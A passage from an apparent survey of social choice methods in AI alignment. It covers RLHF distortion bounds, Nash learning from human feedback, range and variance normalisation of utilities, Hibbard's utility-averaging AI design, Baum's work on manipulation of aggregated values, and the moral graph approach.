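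An error of 0.0005 between two nearly identical answers is harmless in itself, but the model will apply the same weights to new answers. A new answer with features (−1, 2) would be worth 1 to every rater, compared with 0 for N, but the model would score it at −0.47. The danger is greatest for qualities that everyone values but that rarely differ between answers in the training data.

A more flexible reward model doesn't remove the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, prove that unanimity can still fail when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or comes from a neural network with suitably bounded parameters and one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two. They conjecture that the same holds for deeper networks and transformers. Their counterexamples grow with the model. The one for a polynomial of degree 2 requires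 8 answers and the one for degree 10 requires 112, placed very precisely. The theorems show that unanimity isn't guaranteed, but they don't establish how often a large reward model violates it in practice.

### The same comparisons, different welfare

A reward model that fits the comparisons perfectly still can't always identify the answer with the highest average utility. Suppose a fifth of people give answer S a utility of 1 and answer T a utility of 0, while the rest give S 0 and T 0.1. With β at 5, the first group picks S 99 per cent of the time and the second picks T 62 per cent of the time, so each answer wins about half the comparisons. S has the higher average utility, at 0.20 against 0.08 for T. But the same even split would appear if everyone were indifferent, or if each group's utilities for S and T were swapped, in which case T would have the higher average.

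Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much welfare this ambiguity can cost. They define a method's distortion as

distortion = best achievable average utility / average utility under the method

for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2.5 means that people may get only 40 per cent of the utility they could have had. The analysis assumes that every utility lies between 0 and 1, that each person chooses by a Bradley–Terry model with the same β, and that the number of comparisons grows without limit. In the basic version, the two answers in each comparison are independent draws from a fixed distribution.

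If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D(β) = (β/2) · (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

when there are many possible answers. D compares the slope of the choice curve at zero with its average slope over the whole range of utilities, so it measures how much small preferences gain at the expense of large ones. The example with S and T nearly reaches the limit. If there were a thousand answers like T and only one like S, every pair would split evenly, and no rule could find S except by luck.

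Without a limit on how far the language model may move from its original behaviour, RLHF picks the Borda winner. Its distortion is then at most D(β)², and for large β at least about β, which is twice the best possible:

| β | How often people pick an option that is better by 0.1 | Best possible guarantee, D(β) | Upper bound for RLHF, D(β)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 62% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
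| 10 | 73% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

In practice, developers limit how far the language model may move, which makes RLHF's worst case much worse. Gölz and colleagues construct an example in which nearly all the comparisons involve one very popular answer that the original language model almost never gives. Fitting those comparisons well makes the reward model rank the other two answers wrongly. The language model can't move far enough to give the popular answer, so it gives the worse of the other two. In such cases the distortion grows exponentially with β. If the developer doesn't draw the two answers in a pair independently, the distortion may have no bound.

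The same results cover direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, because DPO and RLHF are equivalent in this analysis. But the exponential example depends on a mismatch between the answers that raters compare and the answers the model gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when these answers match.

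These are all worst cases, and typical losses may be far smaller. In the three-person example, choosing A instead of C gives up only 11 per cent of the total utility, a ratio of 1.12, even with raters who never make errors.

### Asking each person more than once

One fix is to collect more judgments from each rater. Suppose everyone in one group is indifferent between two answers, while in another group half strongly prefer one answer and half strongly prefer the other. Both groups split evenly when each rater compares the answers once. If each rater compares them twice, independently, indifferent raters will make the same choice both times about half the time, and raters with strong preferences almost always will.

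The difference matters for any goal that depends on how utility is distributed. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everybody with an answer worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Both answers have the same total utility, but the first has a higher Nash product. The survey cites two papers showing that one comparison per person isn't enough to determine which of two such answers a developer should choose. Two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole mix of preferences in the population, under some conditions on the structure of those preferences, and a developer can then optimise for any goal. Asking people to pick the best of three answers, or recording how long they take to decide, can also provide more information than a single comparison.

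However, the developer has to record which comparisons came from the same person and use a method that takes this into account. Some rules never give more than an equal share of the probability to an answer that loses every majority contest. Gölz and colleagues show that their lower limit of D(β) still applies to all such rules, however many comparisons each person makes. The Borda count is one of these rules, so collecting more comparisons from each person and pooling them as before doesn't improve the guarantee.

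### Learning from pairs without a score

Another repair drops the single score. Nash learning from human feedback, which has nothing to do with the Nash product, trains a language model to hold its own against every rival. If P(π over π′) is the chance that a rater prefers an answer from model π to one from model π′, it looks for

argmax over π of min over π′ of P(π over π′)

The name comes from the Nash equilibrium of a game in which two models each give an answer and the preferred answer wins. Both models have the same options, so a model that plays the equilibrium strategy wins at least half its comparisons against any other model.

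A single score can't represent a cycle, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A cycle can arise even if every rater is consistent. If three equal groups of raters rank the answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, Nash learning gives each answer a third of the time. Social choice theorists have long called this solution a maximal lottery.

Nash learning also achieves the best possible distortion, D(β), and the proof is short. For any person and any two answers x and y, the chance of preferring x, minus one half, is at most

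(β/4) · u(x) − (σ(β) − ½) · u(y)

Now let x come from the Nash model and y from the model with the highest average utility. The Nash model wins at least half the time, so the average of this expression can't be negative. Rearranging gives

average utility of the best model / average utility of the Nash model ≤ (β/4) / (σ(β) − ½) = D(β)

The same argument applies if both models must stay close to the original one, so the guarantee still holds under this limit, which makes RLHF much worse. It also holds no matter how the developer chooses the pairs.

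Nash learning has a better worst case, but it doesn't necessarily recover what the comparisons leave out. It always gives the answer that beats all the others by majority vote, if there is one. In the three-person example with no errors, that answer is A, which RLHF also gives every time. With the 100 raters above, it is G, which 40 of them rank last, while the Borda count would choose the compromise. Exact copies of an answer don't affect the result, but Halpern and colleagues note that near copies can, however close they are.

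### Enforcing unanimity

Ge and colleagues tried basing the loss on majority preferences instead of individual ones. The resulting rules reproduce the majority's ranking whenever one exists and a weighted sum can express it, but they can still violate unanimity. They prove that the same is true of every linear rule that uses only the winner of each majority contest. They propose a version of the Copeland rule that imposes unanimity as a constraint. It satisfies both requirements, but it replaces the usual loss minimisation with a different kind of calculation.

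Hollender and Kraiczy keep the usual training method but change the data. They treat each comparison as an arrow from one answer's features to the other's. Common or long arrows have more influence on the loss, which is how the reward model came to violate the unanimous preference for N′. If the arrows point in all directions equally often and have equal lengths, a linear reward model always respects unanimity, provided that at least two raters have different priorities. Covering all directions equally isn't enough if the lengths differ. A developer can easily equalize the lengths by rescaling each arrow before training, but covering all directions may require reweighting the data or collecting more.

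They suggest applying this to principles instead of people, treating helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness as the voters. Unanimity is more plausible among three principles than among thousands of raters, and it would be hard to defend a reward model that gives the higher score to an answer that is worse on all three.

The reward model's ranking may still differ from the majority's in this ideal setting, but Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is a defect. If 51 per cent of raters have one set of weights and 49 per cent have another, following the majority means adopting the first set completely, and switching to the second if two raters in a hundred change their minds. A blend of the two may be preferable.

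### Setting limits on individual losses

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, start from each person's own weights instead of pooled comparisons. They summarise what a model does by a list of numbers called its impact:

ψ = average over questions of α · (p − ½)

Here α is the difference in features between two possible answers, and p is the probability that the model gives the first. The dot product of ψ and a person's weights is the utility that person gains compared with a model that picks between the answers by coin flip. The possible impacts ψ form a convex set, and everyone's gain is linear in ψ, so a designer can maximise total utility subject to limits on how much any individual loses.

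Suppose a model often faces two yes-or-no questions. Compared with flipping a coin, always answering yes to the first question gives one person 3 points and takes 2 points from another. Always answering yes to the second question gives each of them 1 point. The total is highest if the model always says yes to both, which leaves the first person with 4 points and the second with −1. If the designer requires that nobody do worse than under a coin flip, the model can say yes to the first question at most 75 per cent of the time. At that limit, the first person gets 2.5 points and the second gets 0, so the requirement lowers the total from 3 to 2.5.

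A weighted sum of utilities in which the second person counts 1.5 times as much gives the same solution. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, in general, a floor on individual welfare acts like extra weight for the people who would otherwise fall below it. Once the designer sets the floor, solving the problem gives the weights.

They also show that ordinary RLHF has the same average effect on each person as picking a random rater for each question and following that rater's choice. The result assumes that the model faces the same mix of questions as in training and gives each answer with the probability that the fitted model predicts. Like the lotteries discussed for the Moral Machine, this gives minorities a share of the decisions but doesn't account for how much is at stake in each one. In the worst case, a random draw among perfectly consistent raters loses almost all the achievable welfare.

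The researchers tested several objectives on data about kidney patients, food donations, the Moral Machine's dilemmas and answers from language models. In the language model data, maximising total utility, ordinary RLHF and a random choice of rater all left some of the 2,387 raters worse off than a coin flip would. Floors limited the losses but lowered average welfare, and stricter floors lowered it more. Most of this reduction came from protecting a small number of people.

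The method needs enough answers from each person to estimate their weights, a good set of features, and a forecast of the questions the model will face. People who answer more consistently count for more in the total, as in the Moral Machine study. Somebody also has to choose the floors, which Wojtowicz and colleagues describe as a governance question that they don't address.

### How much the rule changed in the PRISM data

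The failures above could happen, and data from real raters give some idea of how much the choice of rule matters. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues asked 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, to talk to 21 language models in late 2023. Participants rated the answers on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100. Many conversations were about values or controversial subjects.

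The researchers ranked the models by several rules, including average score, average win rate, the Elo ratings used in chess, and a method that follows a random walk from losing models to winning ones. The rankings had Kendall correlations of 0.8 to 1.0, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The 21 models form 210 pairs, so at a correlation of 0.8, two rules disagree about the order of roughly 21 pairs. The rankings were fairly stable at the top and bottom but changed in the middle. Adjusting for how generously each person used the slider made practically no difference.

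This 2024 result concerns models that are now several generations old, but a newer test gives a similar result. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) compares five versions of a small Llama model and gets the same ranking from the Borda count, the Copeland rule, a Bradley–Terry fit and two other methods. Both tests rank finished models by their average performance over many prompts, which smooths out disagreements about particular answers. Neither measures how much a model would change if developers trained it under another rule, and in training a small gap in score can decide almost every answer.

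The choice of raters also mattered in PRISM. One model rose seven places in the ranking when only participants in Africa were counted, and another fell seven places when only those in Asia were. With random samples of 100 people, almost any of the top ten models could rank highly. No rule could produce a favourite that most people shared. Among US participants, even the most popular model was the top choice only 45 per cent of the time when it appeared alongside up to three others.

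## Adding up everyone's utilities in a single AI system

A reward model learns from comparisons, which give little information about how strongly people hold their preferences. A system that could predict people's answers well enough might use numerical ratings instead. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) describes such a system, in which an AI more intelligent than humans would estimate how much each person values each possible future, on a scale from 0 to 1, and act to maximize the average. Nobody has built it, and Hibbard accepts that no computer could solve its equations exactly. The design is still useful here because it chooses by summing everyone's utilities, with no other rule to correct the resulting mistakes.

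### How the system would work

Hibbard's design has two stages. In the first, a system that can't act on the world observes how people interact with one another and with simpler AI assistants, and learns a statistical model of society that includes every individual. Hibbard separates the stages so that the system has nothing to gain by reporting a false model.

In the second stage, another system uses the model to predict the futures that its possible actions could lead to. It lets a simulated version of each person explore each future, through pictures and sound, and asks for a score between 0 and 1. Parents answer for young children. The model gives probabilities for a person's answers, not a single answer, so the system takes their expected value as the person's utility uᵢ(x). With n people, the value of a future x is then

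U(x) = (1/n) · Σᵢ uᵢ(x)

and the system chooses the actions with the highest expected value over time.

Two details of Hibbard's design stop the AI from raising the average in unwanted ways. People today score possible futures by their current values, because if the people living in a future scored it, the AI could alter their brains to make them easier to please. The average also covers only people who already exist, so the AI cannot raise it by creating millions of contented new ones. The system regularly relearns people's values because they change, and Hibbard thinks an AI serving outdated values would be a catastrophe.

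If the model predicts that someone will be dead when the system collects scores, that person counts as 0. Suppose three people's scores are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, which average 0.6. If the system dropped the dead from the calculation, the third person's death would raise the average to 0.85. Counting that person as 0 lowers it to 0.57.

### One person, one vote

Hibbard concedes that there is no rigorous basis for adding different people's utilities, but defends doing so because an AI unable to combine people's values could serve only one person, who would become a dictator. Each person's utilities are limited to between 0 and 1, which gives everyone the same maximum influence. Hibbard compares this to "one person, one vote". Averaging over many people also evens out random inconsistencies in their answers.

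The argument about dictators supports having some aggregation rule, but not this one in particular, since a Borda count, a Nash product or a lottery would also avoid a dictator. The limits on scores also don't guarantee equal influence. Someone who scores every future between 0.4 and 0.5 has a tenth of the influence of someone who uses the whole scale. This may be right if the first person cares less, but the narrow range may only reflect a cautious way of answering.

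The system could remove such differences by rescaling everyone's scores so that each person's lowest is 0 and highest is 1. In the three-person example, this changes the winner from C to B, although nobody's preferences have changed.

Hibbard also considers Rawls's rule of putting the worst-off first. Maximising the lowest utility would select A, where the lowest is P3's 0.17, because B and C are each somebody's worst outcome. But under this rule, one person whom nothing could satisfy would determine the choice for everyone. As a compromise, Hibbard adds f(uᵢ) instead of uᵢ, where f rises more slowly at higher utilities. With f(u) = log₂(1 + u), A gets 1.99, B 1.97 and C 1.00, so A is chosen again. Hibbard doesn't specify f, although its shape determines how much protection minorities get.

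### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi gave a stronger reason for adding utilities in 1955. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the theorem with two premises:

- **Expected utility.** Each person's evaluation of risky prospects follows expected utility theory, and so does the moral evaluation of those prospects.
- **Pareto.** If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good morally. If it is also better for someone, it is morally better.

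These premises imply that the moral value of an outcome is a weighted sum of people's utilities. The proof for two people, Ann and Bob, uses only coin tosses. We assign a moral value of 1 to the outcome in which both get their best result, and 0 to the one in which both get their worst. We write w for the moral value of Ann getting her best while Bob gets his worst, and v for the value of the reverse.

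Suppose Ann gets a result with utility a on her own scale from 0 to 1. By the definition of utility, this is as good for her as a gamble that gives her the best result on her scale with probability a and the worst otherwise. If Bob gets his worst result either way, then by the Pareto premise Ann's result and the gamble are morally equal, so the outcome is worth a · w. By the same reasoning, an outcome that gives Bob utility b and Ann her worst result is worth b · v.

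Now let x be the moral value of Ann getting a and Bob getting b together, and compare two ways of tossing a coin:

| | Heads | Tails | Expected moral value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint toss | Ann gets a, Bob gets b | Both get their worst | ½x |
| Separate toss | Ann gets a, Bob gets his worst | Bob gets b, Ann gets her worst | ½(a · w) + ½(b · v) |

Ann has an even chance of a and of her worst result under both tosses, and Bob has an even chance of b and of his. The tosses are equally good for each of them, so by the Pareto premise they are morally equal, and

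x = w · a + v · b

This proof assumes that any result for Ann can occur together with any result for Bob. Other proofs don't need this assumption, but without it the weights may not be unique.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't determine the weights w and v. In the three-person example, with utilities stretched to run from 0 to 1, changing only P3's weight can make any outcome win:

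| Weights on P1, P2 and P3 | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1.86 | 1.96 | 1.00 | B |
| 1, 1, 2 | 2.04 | 1.96 | 2.00 | A |
| 1, 1, 3 | 2.21 | 1.96 | 3.00 | C |

All three rows satisfy Harsanyi's premises. To justify equal weights, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. Applying this principle requires knowing when two people are equally well off, which can't be determined from their preferences alone.

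Narens and Skyrms illustrate the difficulty with Adam and Eve, who are deciding which one should do the washing. They need to know whether Adam would lose less by doing it than Eve would gain by avoiding it. Even if they knew each other's preferences perfectly, they wouldn't know how many of Adam's units of utility equal one of Eve's. An AI that had modelled both of them perfectly would have the same problem.

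Harsanyi replied that anyone who accepts the premises must act as if such comparisons were possible, just as a rational person facing uncertainty must act as if they had probabilities. This means a designer can't avoid choosing weights, but it doesn't help them find the right ones.

Even with equal weights, the theorem may not support utilitarianism, which adds up well-being. The economist Amartya Sen objected that utility in Harsanyi's sense also reflects attitudes to risk. If each person's utility is the square root of their well-being, five units of well-being for each of two people give a total utility of 4.47, while ten for one and none for the other give 3.16, although total well-being is the same. Adding utilities would in that case give priority to the worse off, as Hibbard's curve does. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk accept Sen's point but think the theorem still matters, because it links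 the right attitude to inequality between people with the right attitude to risk within one life.

Critics have also rejected both premises. The economist Peter Diamond questioned expected utility as a standard for moral evaluation. If two patients have equal claims to one heart, the theorem implies that tossing a coin is no better than giving the heart to one of them without a toss. Many people think the toss is fairer. A defender can reply that skipping the toss harms the loser by treating them unfairly, and that this harm belongs in the loser's utility.

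Others accept the Pareto premise for known outcomes but not for gambles. For example, a policy might slightly benefit 99 people and ruin one, chosen at random. Each of the hundred might think the risk worth taking, even though someone is certain to be ruined. In *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024), Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey also argue that welfare analysis based on Harsanyi's theorem can overlook how benefits are distributed. They propose a form of utilitarianism that applies to a society's choices instead of a ranking of outcomes.

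The theorem has a further problem when people disagree about probabilities. Two people may both favour a bet because each expects to win, so their agreement is a poor reason to hold it. Hibbard's design avoids this because the AI makes all the predictions and people only score the results. For groups that must also combine their members' beliefs, *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) proves that, given continuity and a minimal Pareto condition, only one family of rules lets the group both choose rationally and learn rationally from evidence. These rules add people's utilities and multiply their probabilities.

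### Range or variance

Range normalisation rescales each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, argue instead for variance normalisation, which gives each person's utilities the same spread around their average. They mainly discuss how one person should weigh competing moral theories, but they expect their arguments to bear on comparisons between people too. They judge normalisation methods by "equal say", the idea that theories, or people, with the same weight should have the same influence over decisions.

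Range normalisation scales each person's utilities using only their best and worst futures. Suppose there are ten possible futures. Kim gives five of them 1 and the other five 0. Lee gives one future 1, one future 0, four futures 0.6 and four futures 0.4. If Kim and Lee disagree about two of the eight futures that Lee rates 0.6 or 0.4, Kim's preference can count for 1 and Lee's for at most 0.2. It would then take at least six people like Lee to outvote Kim.

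Variance normalisation divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation, which is 0.5 for Kim and 0.24 for Lee. Kim's preference now counts for 2 and Lee's for 0.83, so three people like Lee would together outweigh Kim. In a choice between Lee's best and worst futures, Lee's preference counts for 4.2, about twice as much as Kim's.

MacAskill and colleagues give a more extreme case. Sophie is 99 per cent confident in a form of utilitarianism whose worst possible outcome is ten billion lives of agony, and 1 per cent confident in a view that lying is absolutely wrong. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying. Range normalisation treats the lie under the absolutist view as equal in badness to the ten billion lives of agony under utilitarianism, so it forbids her to lie.

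A geometric argument also supports variance normalisation. A person's utilities can be treated as the coordinates of a point, with one coordinate for each future. People who are indifferent between all futures lie on a straight line, where all the coordinates are equal. A person's distance from that line is a natural measure of their influence, and it is proportional to the standard deviation, so variance normalisation puts everyone at the same distance. But this assumes ordinary straight-line distance. If distance means the largest difference in any one coordinate, the same argument supports range normalisation. MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge this, and also rely on a second argument from voting power.

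One objection is that some theories may have more at stake than others, and that a theory can't be treated unfairly. This objection is weaker for people, who can be treated unfairly. Still, variance normalisation, like range normalisation, discards real differences in how much people care.

### Which futures count as possible

Both methods depend on the list of futures. The table below applies them to the three-person example, first without C, then with all three outcomes, and finally with an added catastrophe that scores 0 on safety, liberty and nature. The variance totals show how many standard deviations each outcome is above or below people's averages, added over the three people:

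| Possible futures | Range totals for A, B, C | Variance totals for A, B, C | Winner under both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2.00, 1.00, – | 1.00, −1.00, – | A |
| A, B and C | 1.86, 1.96, 1.00 | 0.56, 0.81, −1.37 | B |
| A, B, C and the catastrophe | 2.18, 2.15, 2.19 | 1.38, 1.30, 1.48 | C |

Adding the catastrophe changes the winner from B to C, even though nobody wants the catastrophe. C was previously the worst outcome for P1 and P2, so both gave it 0. Now that the catastrophe is the worst outcome, each gives C about 0.6 under range normalisation. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, notes in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that under all the normalisations he considers, the choice can change in this way when the available options change.

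The problem is serious for a powerful AI because some of the futures it could consider are terrible. Under range normalisation, the more someone dreads the worst of these futures, the less weight their other preferences get. A person who thinks human extinction is a thousand times worse than any ordinary disappointment would have almost no say in ordinary decisions.

Normalising separately for each decision, over only the options available, avoids this but creates another problem. With two options, both methods reduce to a majority vote, because each person's preference counts the same. Majority preferences can form a cycle, so an AI could keep switching between the same options. MacAskill and colleagues therefore prefer to normalise once, across all the decisions that might arise, which also lets some decisions matter more to a person than others. However, someone then has to settle how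 likely each decision and option is, and MacAskill and colleagues admit that the result would be hard to use in practice.

In *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, Armstrong suggests a different reference point: the utility each person could expect if someone drawn at random chose the outcome. Each person's unit is the gap between that and the utility of their favourite outcome. In the three-person example, B wins, and it still wins after the catastrophe is added because nobody would choose the catastrophe. Adding copies of an existing option has no effect either. But removing C still makes A win, and each person's scale now depends on what everyone else wants.

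### Incentives to exaggerate

Range normalisation rewards people for exaggerating their preferences. If P1 reports their true values, 1 for A and 0.96 for B, then B wins. If P1 instead reports 0.8 for B, B's total falls to 1.80 and A wins with 1.86. If all three people give their favourite 1 and everything else 0, the outcomes tie at 1, and P1's scores no longer reflect that they value B almost as much as A.

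Variance normalisation discourages exaggeration, because widening the gap between two outcomes increases the spread and so shrinks the other gaps. People who have no idea which outcomes could win can do best by reporting honestly, but people who do know can still gain by lying. If P1 claims to find B as bad as C, A wins under variance normalisation too. P1 gives up any influence over the choice between B and C, but loses nothing because C had no chance of winning. Armstrong points out that the same incentive to lie can arise under every method he compares, and his random-dictator version doesn't remove it.

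In Hibbard's system, the AI questions simulated people instead of having real people vote. This makes it harder to give a single false answer, but people still have an incentive to misrepresent their preferences. Those who knew how the system worked could behave for years as if they found compromise unbearable, and a faithful simulation of a strategic person might answer strategically.

### Ranking policies instead of adding utilities

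In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) try to avoid comparing people's utilities. A person's behaviour can reveal which policies they prefer, but not the unit in which their utility is measured. Ranking policies doesn't require that unit, but an AI has far too many possible policies for anyone to list.

One solution treats policies as points in a geometric shape. Each point records how often a policy leads the AI to take each action in each situation. A policy's rank for a person is the share of the shape's volume taken up by policies that person likes less, and its Borda score is the sum of these shares across everyone.

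For example, suppose an AI divides its time among three tasks, and each of three people cares about a different one. If each person's utility is the share of time their task gets, the utilities add up to 1 however the AI divides its time, so the sum can't choose between an equal split and giving one person everything. The possible divisions form a triangle. A person whose task gets a share t prefers the result to a fraction 1 − (1 − t)² of the triangle, so the Borda scores are:

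| Division of time | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to one task | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Half each to two tasks | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 1.50 |
| A third each | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 1.67 |

The equal split wins. Alamdari and colleagues adapt other voting methods in the same way. One gives groups a veto in proportion to their size, so that 60 per cent of people can block a policy if they all prefer more than 40 per cent of the possible policies to it. Another, quantile fairness, selects a policy that ranks as high as possible for everyone, and it did especially well in their experiments on fairness.

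Rankings lose information about strength of preference, except where the volumes reflect it. Finding the winner under the Borda count or approval voting is also computationally hard, although the researchers solved their test problems with standard optimisation software. Quantile fairness and the proportional veto are easier to compute.

The approach also still depends on what counts as possible. If the AI could also spend time on seven tasks that nobody wants, each person who got a third of its time would do better than under 97 per cent of all policies, instead of 56 per cent. A share of volume is also a number from 0 to 1, so the Borda version replaces one common scale with another. Its advantage is that the new scale doesn't change when someone's utilities are multiplied by ten.

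### Who counts, and how to ask them

In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Seth Baum, who directs a think tank called the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, argues that the formula is only part of the problem. He says a designer who wants an AI to follow society's values must first decide whose values count, how to measure them and how to combine them. The AI can't make these decisions by consulting society, because the answer would depend on whom it asked and how. For example, women first gained the vote in the United States because men voted to give it to them.

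Hibbard counts the values of living humans on a list that the designers draw up. Its members can later add people by consensus, which gives the original members control over who joins. Animals and future generations have no scores of their own, although future generations could vastly outnumber people alive today. Baum notes that including them raises new difficulties. Someone would have to guess what a cow or an unborn person wants, and if AI systems counted, anyone could outvote humanity by copying software. Hibbard could reply that people may score a future highly because it is good for their descendants or for animals, but this protects these groups only as far as people alive today care about them.

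Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people value the future relative to the present. The estimates ranged from people valuing future benefits more than present ones to people giving future benefits no value, partly because the studies used different methods. A single person can also give conflicting evidence. If an environmentalist drives fast, an AI that asked about her values would give her a slow car, but one that watched her drive would give her a fast one. Hibbard's method of letting people explore each future should produce better-informed answers than a questionnaire, but the designers still decide what to show and for how long.

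Baum points to people who hold some values sacred and refuse to trade them off. If one person would never permit heavy pollution and another would never permit limits on driving, both preferences are in effect infinite. Capping utilities at 1 resolves the conflict by treating both as finite, which misrepresents what each person believes. Allowing infinite utilities would be worse for a sum, because a single one would determine the total and two opposing ones would leave it undefined.

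Baum concludes that the case for following society's values is weaker than it looks, because designers can reduce how far they impose their own views but can't avoid imposing some. This doesn't show that designers should choose an ethical theory instead because, as Baum acknowledges, they would also have to decide whether a utilitarian AI should count animals, future people and other AI systems. Giving people some say still seems better than giving them none, provided the designers justify these decisions openly.

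### Changing the voters instead of the votes

People might also change which values the AI aggregates. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (2024), Baum lists ways to do this, from loaded questions to forced assimilation and mass killing. If an AI follows the values of everyone alive, a group can make its own values prevail by killing those who disagree. Baum argues that past violence has already had this effect, since the genocide of Indigenous peoples reduced the number of people who hold their values today.

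Hibbard's rule of counting the dead as 0 doesn't prevent this. It gives the AI a reason to keep people alive, but once someone has died, their 0 is the same in every future, so it no longer affects which future the AI chooses. If P1 and P2 died, the AI would choose C. Keeping murder victims' last known scores would remove the incentive to kill them, but it would also let the dead influence the AI's choices indefinitely.

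A group could also gain influence by having more children or, if AI systems counted, by copying them. Others could hack the system or mislead the people who design it. Baum doesn't regard all influence as bad. Teaching ethics changes people's values too, and most people welcome it. Separating acceptable from unacceptable influence requires a standard that doesn't come from the aggregated values, since the influence changes those values.

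Some protections are already used in elections, such as laws against violence and fraud, and Baum adds secure design and diplomacy. Baum also suggests a hybrid, in which an AI mainly maximises total experienced well-being and follows people's stated values where this reduces well-being only slightly. Killing dissenters would then count heavily against a plan, whatever the survivors wanted. However, someone could manipulate the hybrid by changing how much well-being certain beings can experience. These are warnings about future systems, since as of 2024 Baum found few working systems that combine society's values, most of them for research.

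### Preferences about other people's lives

A sum of utilities also includes people's preferences about one another. Suppose 60 people mildly want to ban a minority's religious practice, which ten people follow. A ban would raise the utility of each of the 60 by 0.2 and lower the utility of each of the ten by 1. The total gain of 12 exceeds the total loss of 10, so a system that maximises the sum would choose the ban, even though it affects only the ten people's lives.

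The simplest remedy is to ignore all preferences about other people. But this would also exclude the wish that nobody be tortured or enslaved, along with most views about what kind of society to live in. A narrower remedy excludes only preferences for others to do badly. It would exclude spite but probably not support for the ban, since its supporters may sincerely think they are helping. The line is also hard to draw, because wanting to be richer than one's neighbours is partly a wish for them to be poorer.

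Adding up utilities also causes problems when people care about each other. Suppose Ann's utility is her own benefit plus half of Bob's utility, and Bob's is his own benefit plus half of Ann's. One unit of benefit to Ann then gives her a utility of 1.33 and Bob 0.67, because each is pleased that the other is pleased. The total is 2, but the same benefit to a person without friends adds only 1, so an AI that maximised the sum would favour people with many friends. If Ann and Bob each cared about the other's utility as much as their own benefit, the total would have no finite value. Counting only half of the other person's own benefit, instead of half of their utility, removes this feedback, but the total is still 1.5.

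Giving everyone the same total influence reverses the bias. Suppose two people have one unit of influence each. A selfish person uses all of theirs for their own benefit, while a kind person splits theirs equally between the two of them. The selfish person's interests then receive 1.5 units and the kind person's only 0.5. This result is defensible because the kind person gets what they asked for, but it gives people a reason to hide their concern for others or to care less about them.

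The result of adding up utilities depends on what they measure. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk state Harsanyi's theorem in terms of what is good for each person, so a person's wish about a stranger's religion would count only if fulfilling it improved that person's own life. Hibbard uses people's own judgements as scores, whether selfish or altruistic, and trusts them more than rules that officials would have to interpret. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) challenge the assumption that preferences adequately represent human values. A designer who still adds up utilities must decide which of each person's wishes to count before rescaling the utilities.

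## The moral graph: reconciling values without adding them

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) propose combining values without weights or utilities. They collect descriptions of people's values, ask which values are wiser than others in a given situation, and link the values in a network called a moral graph. A language model would then follow the value ranked wisest for its situation. OpenAI supported the work through a programme on democratic input to AI.

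### From an answer to a values card

Klingefjord and colleagues define values more narrowly than most of the studies above. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they count something as a value only if people use it to choose between options and care about it for its own sake. For example, someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may want one that is open and suits an intimate conversation, but only the second criterion reflects a value.

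Single words are too vague to describe values. One person who values honesty watches for gaps in their evidence, while another watches for ways their words could mislead. The researchers therefore describe each value on a "values card", which has a title, a short summary, and a list of what a person pays attention to when using that value to make a choice.

Participants picked one of three questions a chatbot might receive. A Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do, a parent asks how to make a 10-year-old do his homework, and someone asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January used. A GPT-4 chatbot then interviewed participants about what a good answer should consider. If they replied with a slogan or a rule, it asked what good the rule protects, when they had lived by it, or whom they admired for doing so. Once it had enough detail, it wrote a card, which the participant could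 correct.

In a published transcript, a participant begins by calling abortion murder. They then recall being scared at college when they thought they were pregnant, and say they now turn to the Bible for guidance. The interviewer offers a card called "Religious Adherence", which instructs ChatGPT to help users follow their own religious beliefs. The participant accepts this for Christians but objects three times to encouraging any other faith. The interviewer replies that the card wouldn't guide conversations with all users, which is hard to reconcile with the purpose of the graph. The interview ends with the card unchanged, so the method left out the part of the participant's view that conflicted most with other people's.

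GPT-4 also compares each new card with the existing ones and merges cards that would direct someone's attention to the same things. Afterwards, 95 per cent of participants said that the merged card represented them well.

### Which value is wiser

In this method, one value is wiser than another in a given context if someone who learns to choose by the first no longer needs the second. The wiser value might clarify what was important about the other, or balance it against a further concern. To find such pairs, GPT-4 groups related cards and writes stories about fictional people who move from one value to another and explain why. Each participant reads three stories and says whether the person in each became wiser, or answers "not sure". If a majority agrees, the graph gains a link from the less wise value to the wiser one, labelled with a context such as "when advising someone in distress".

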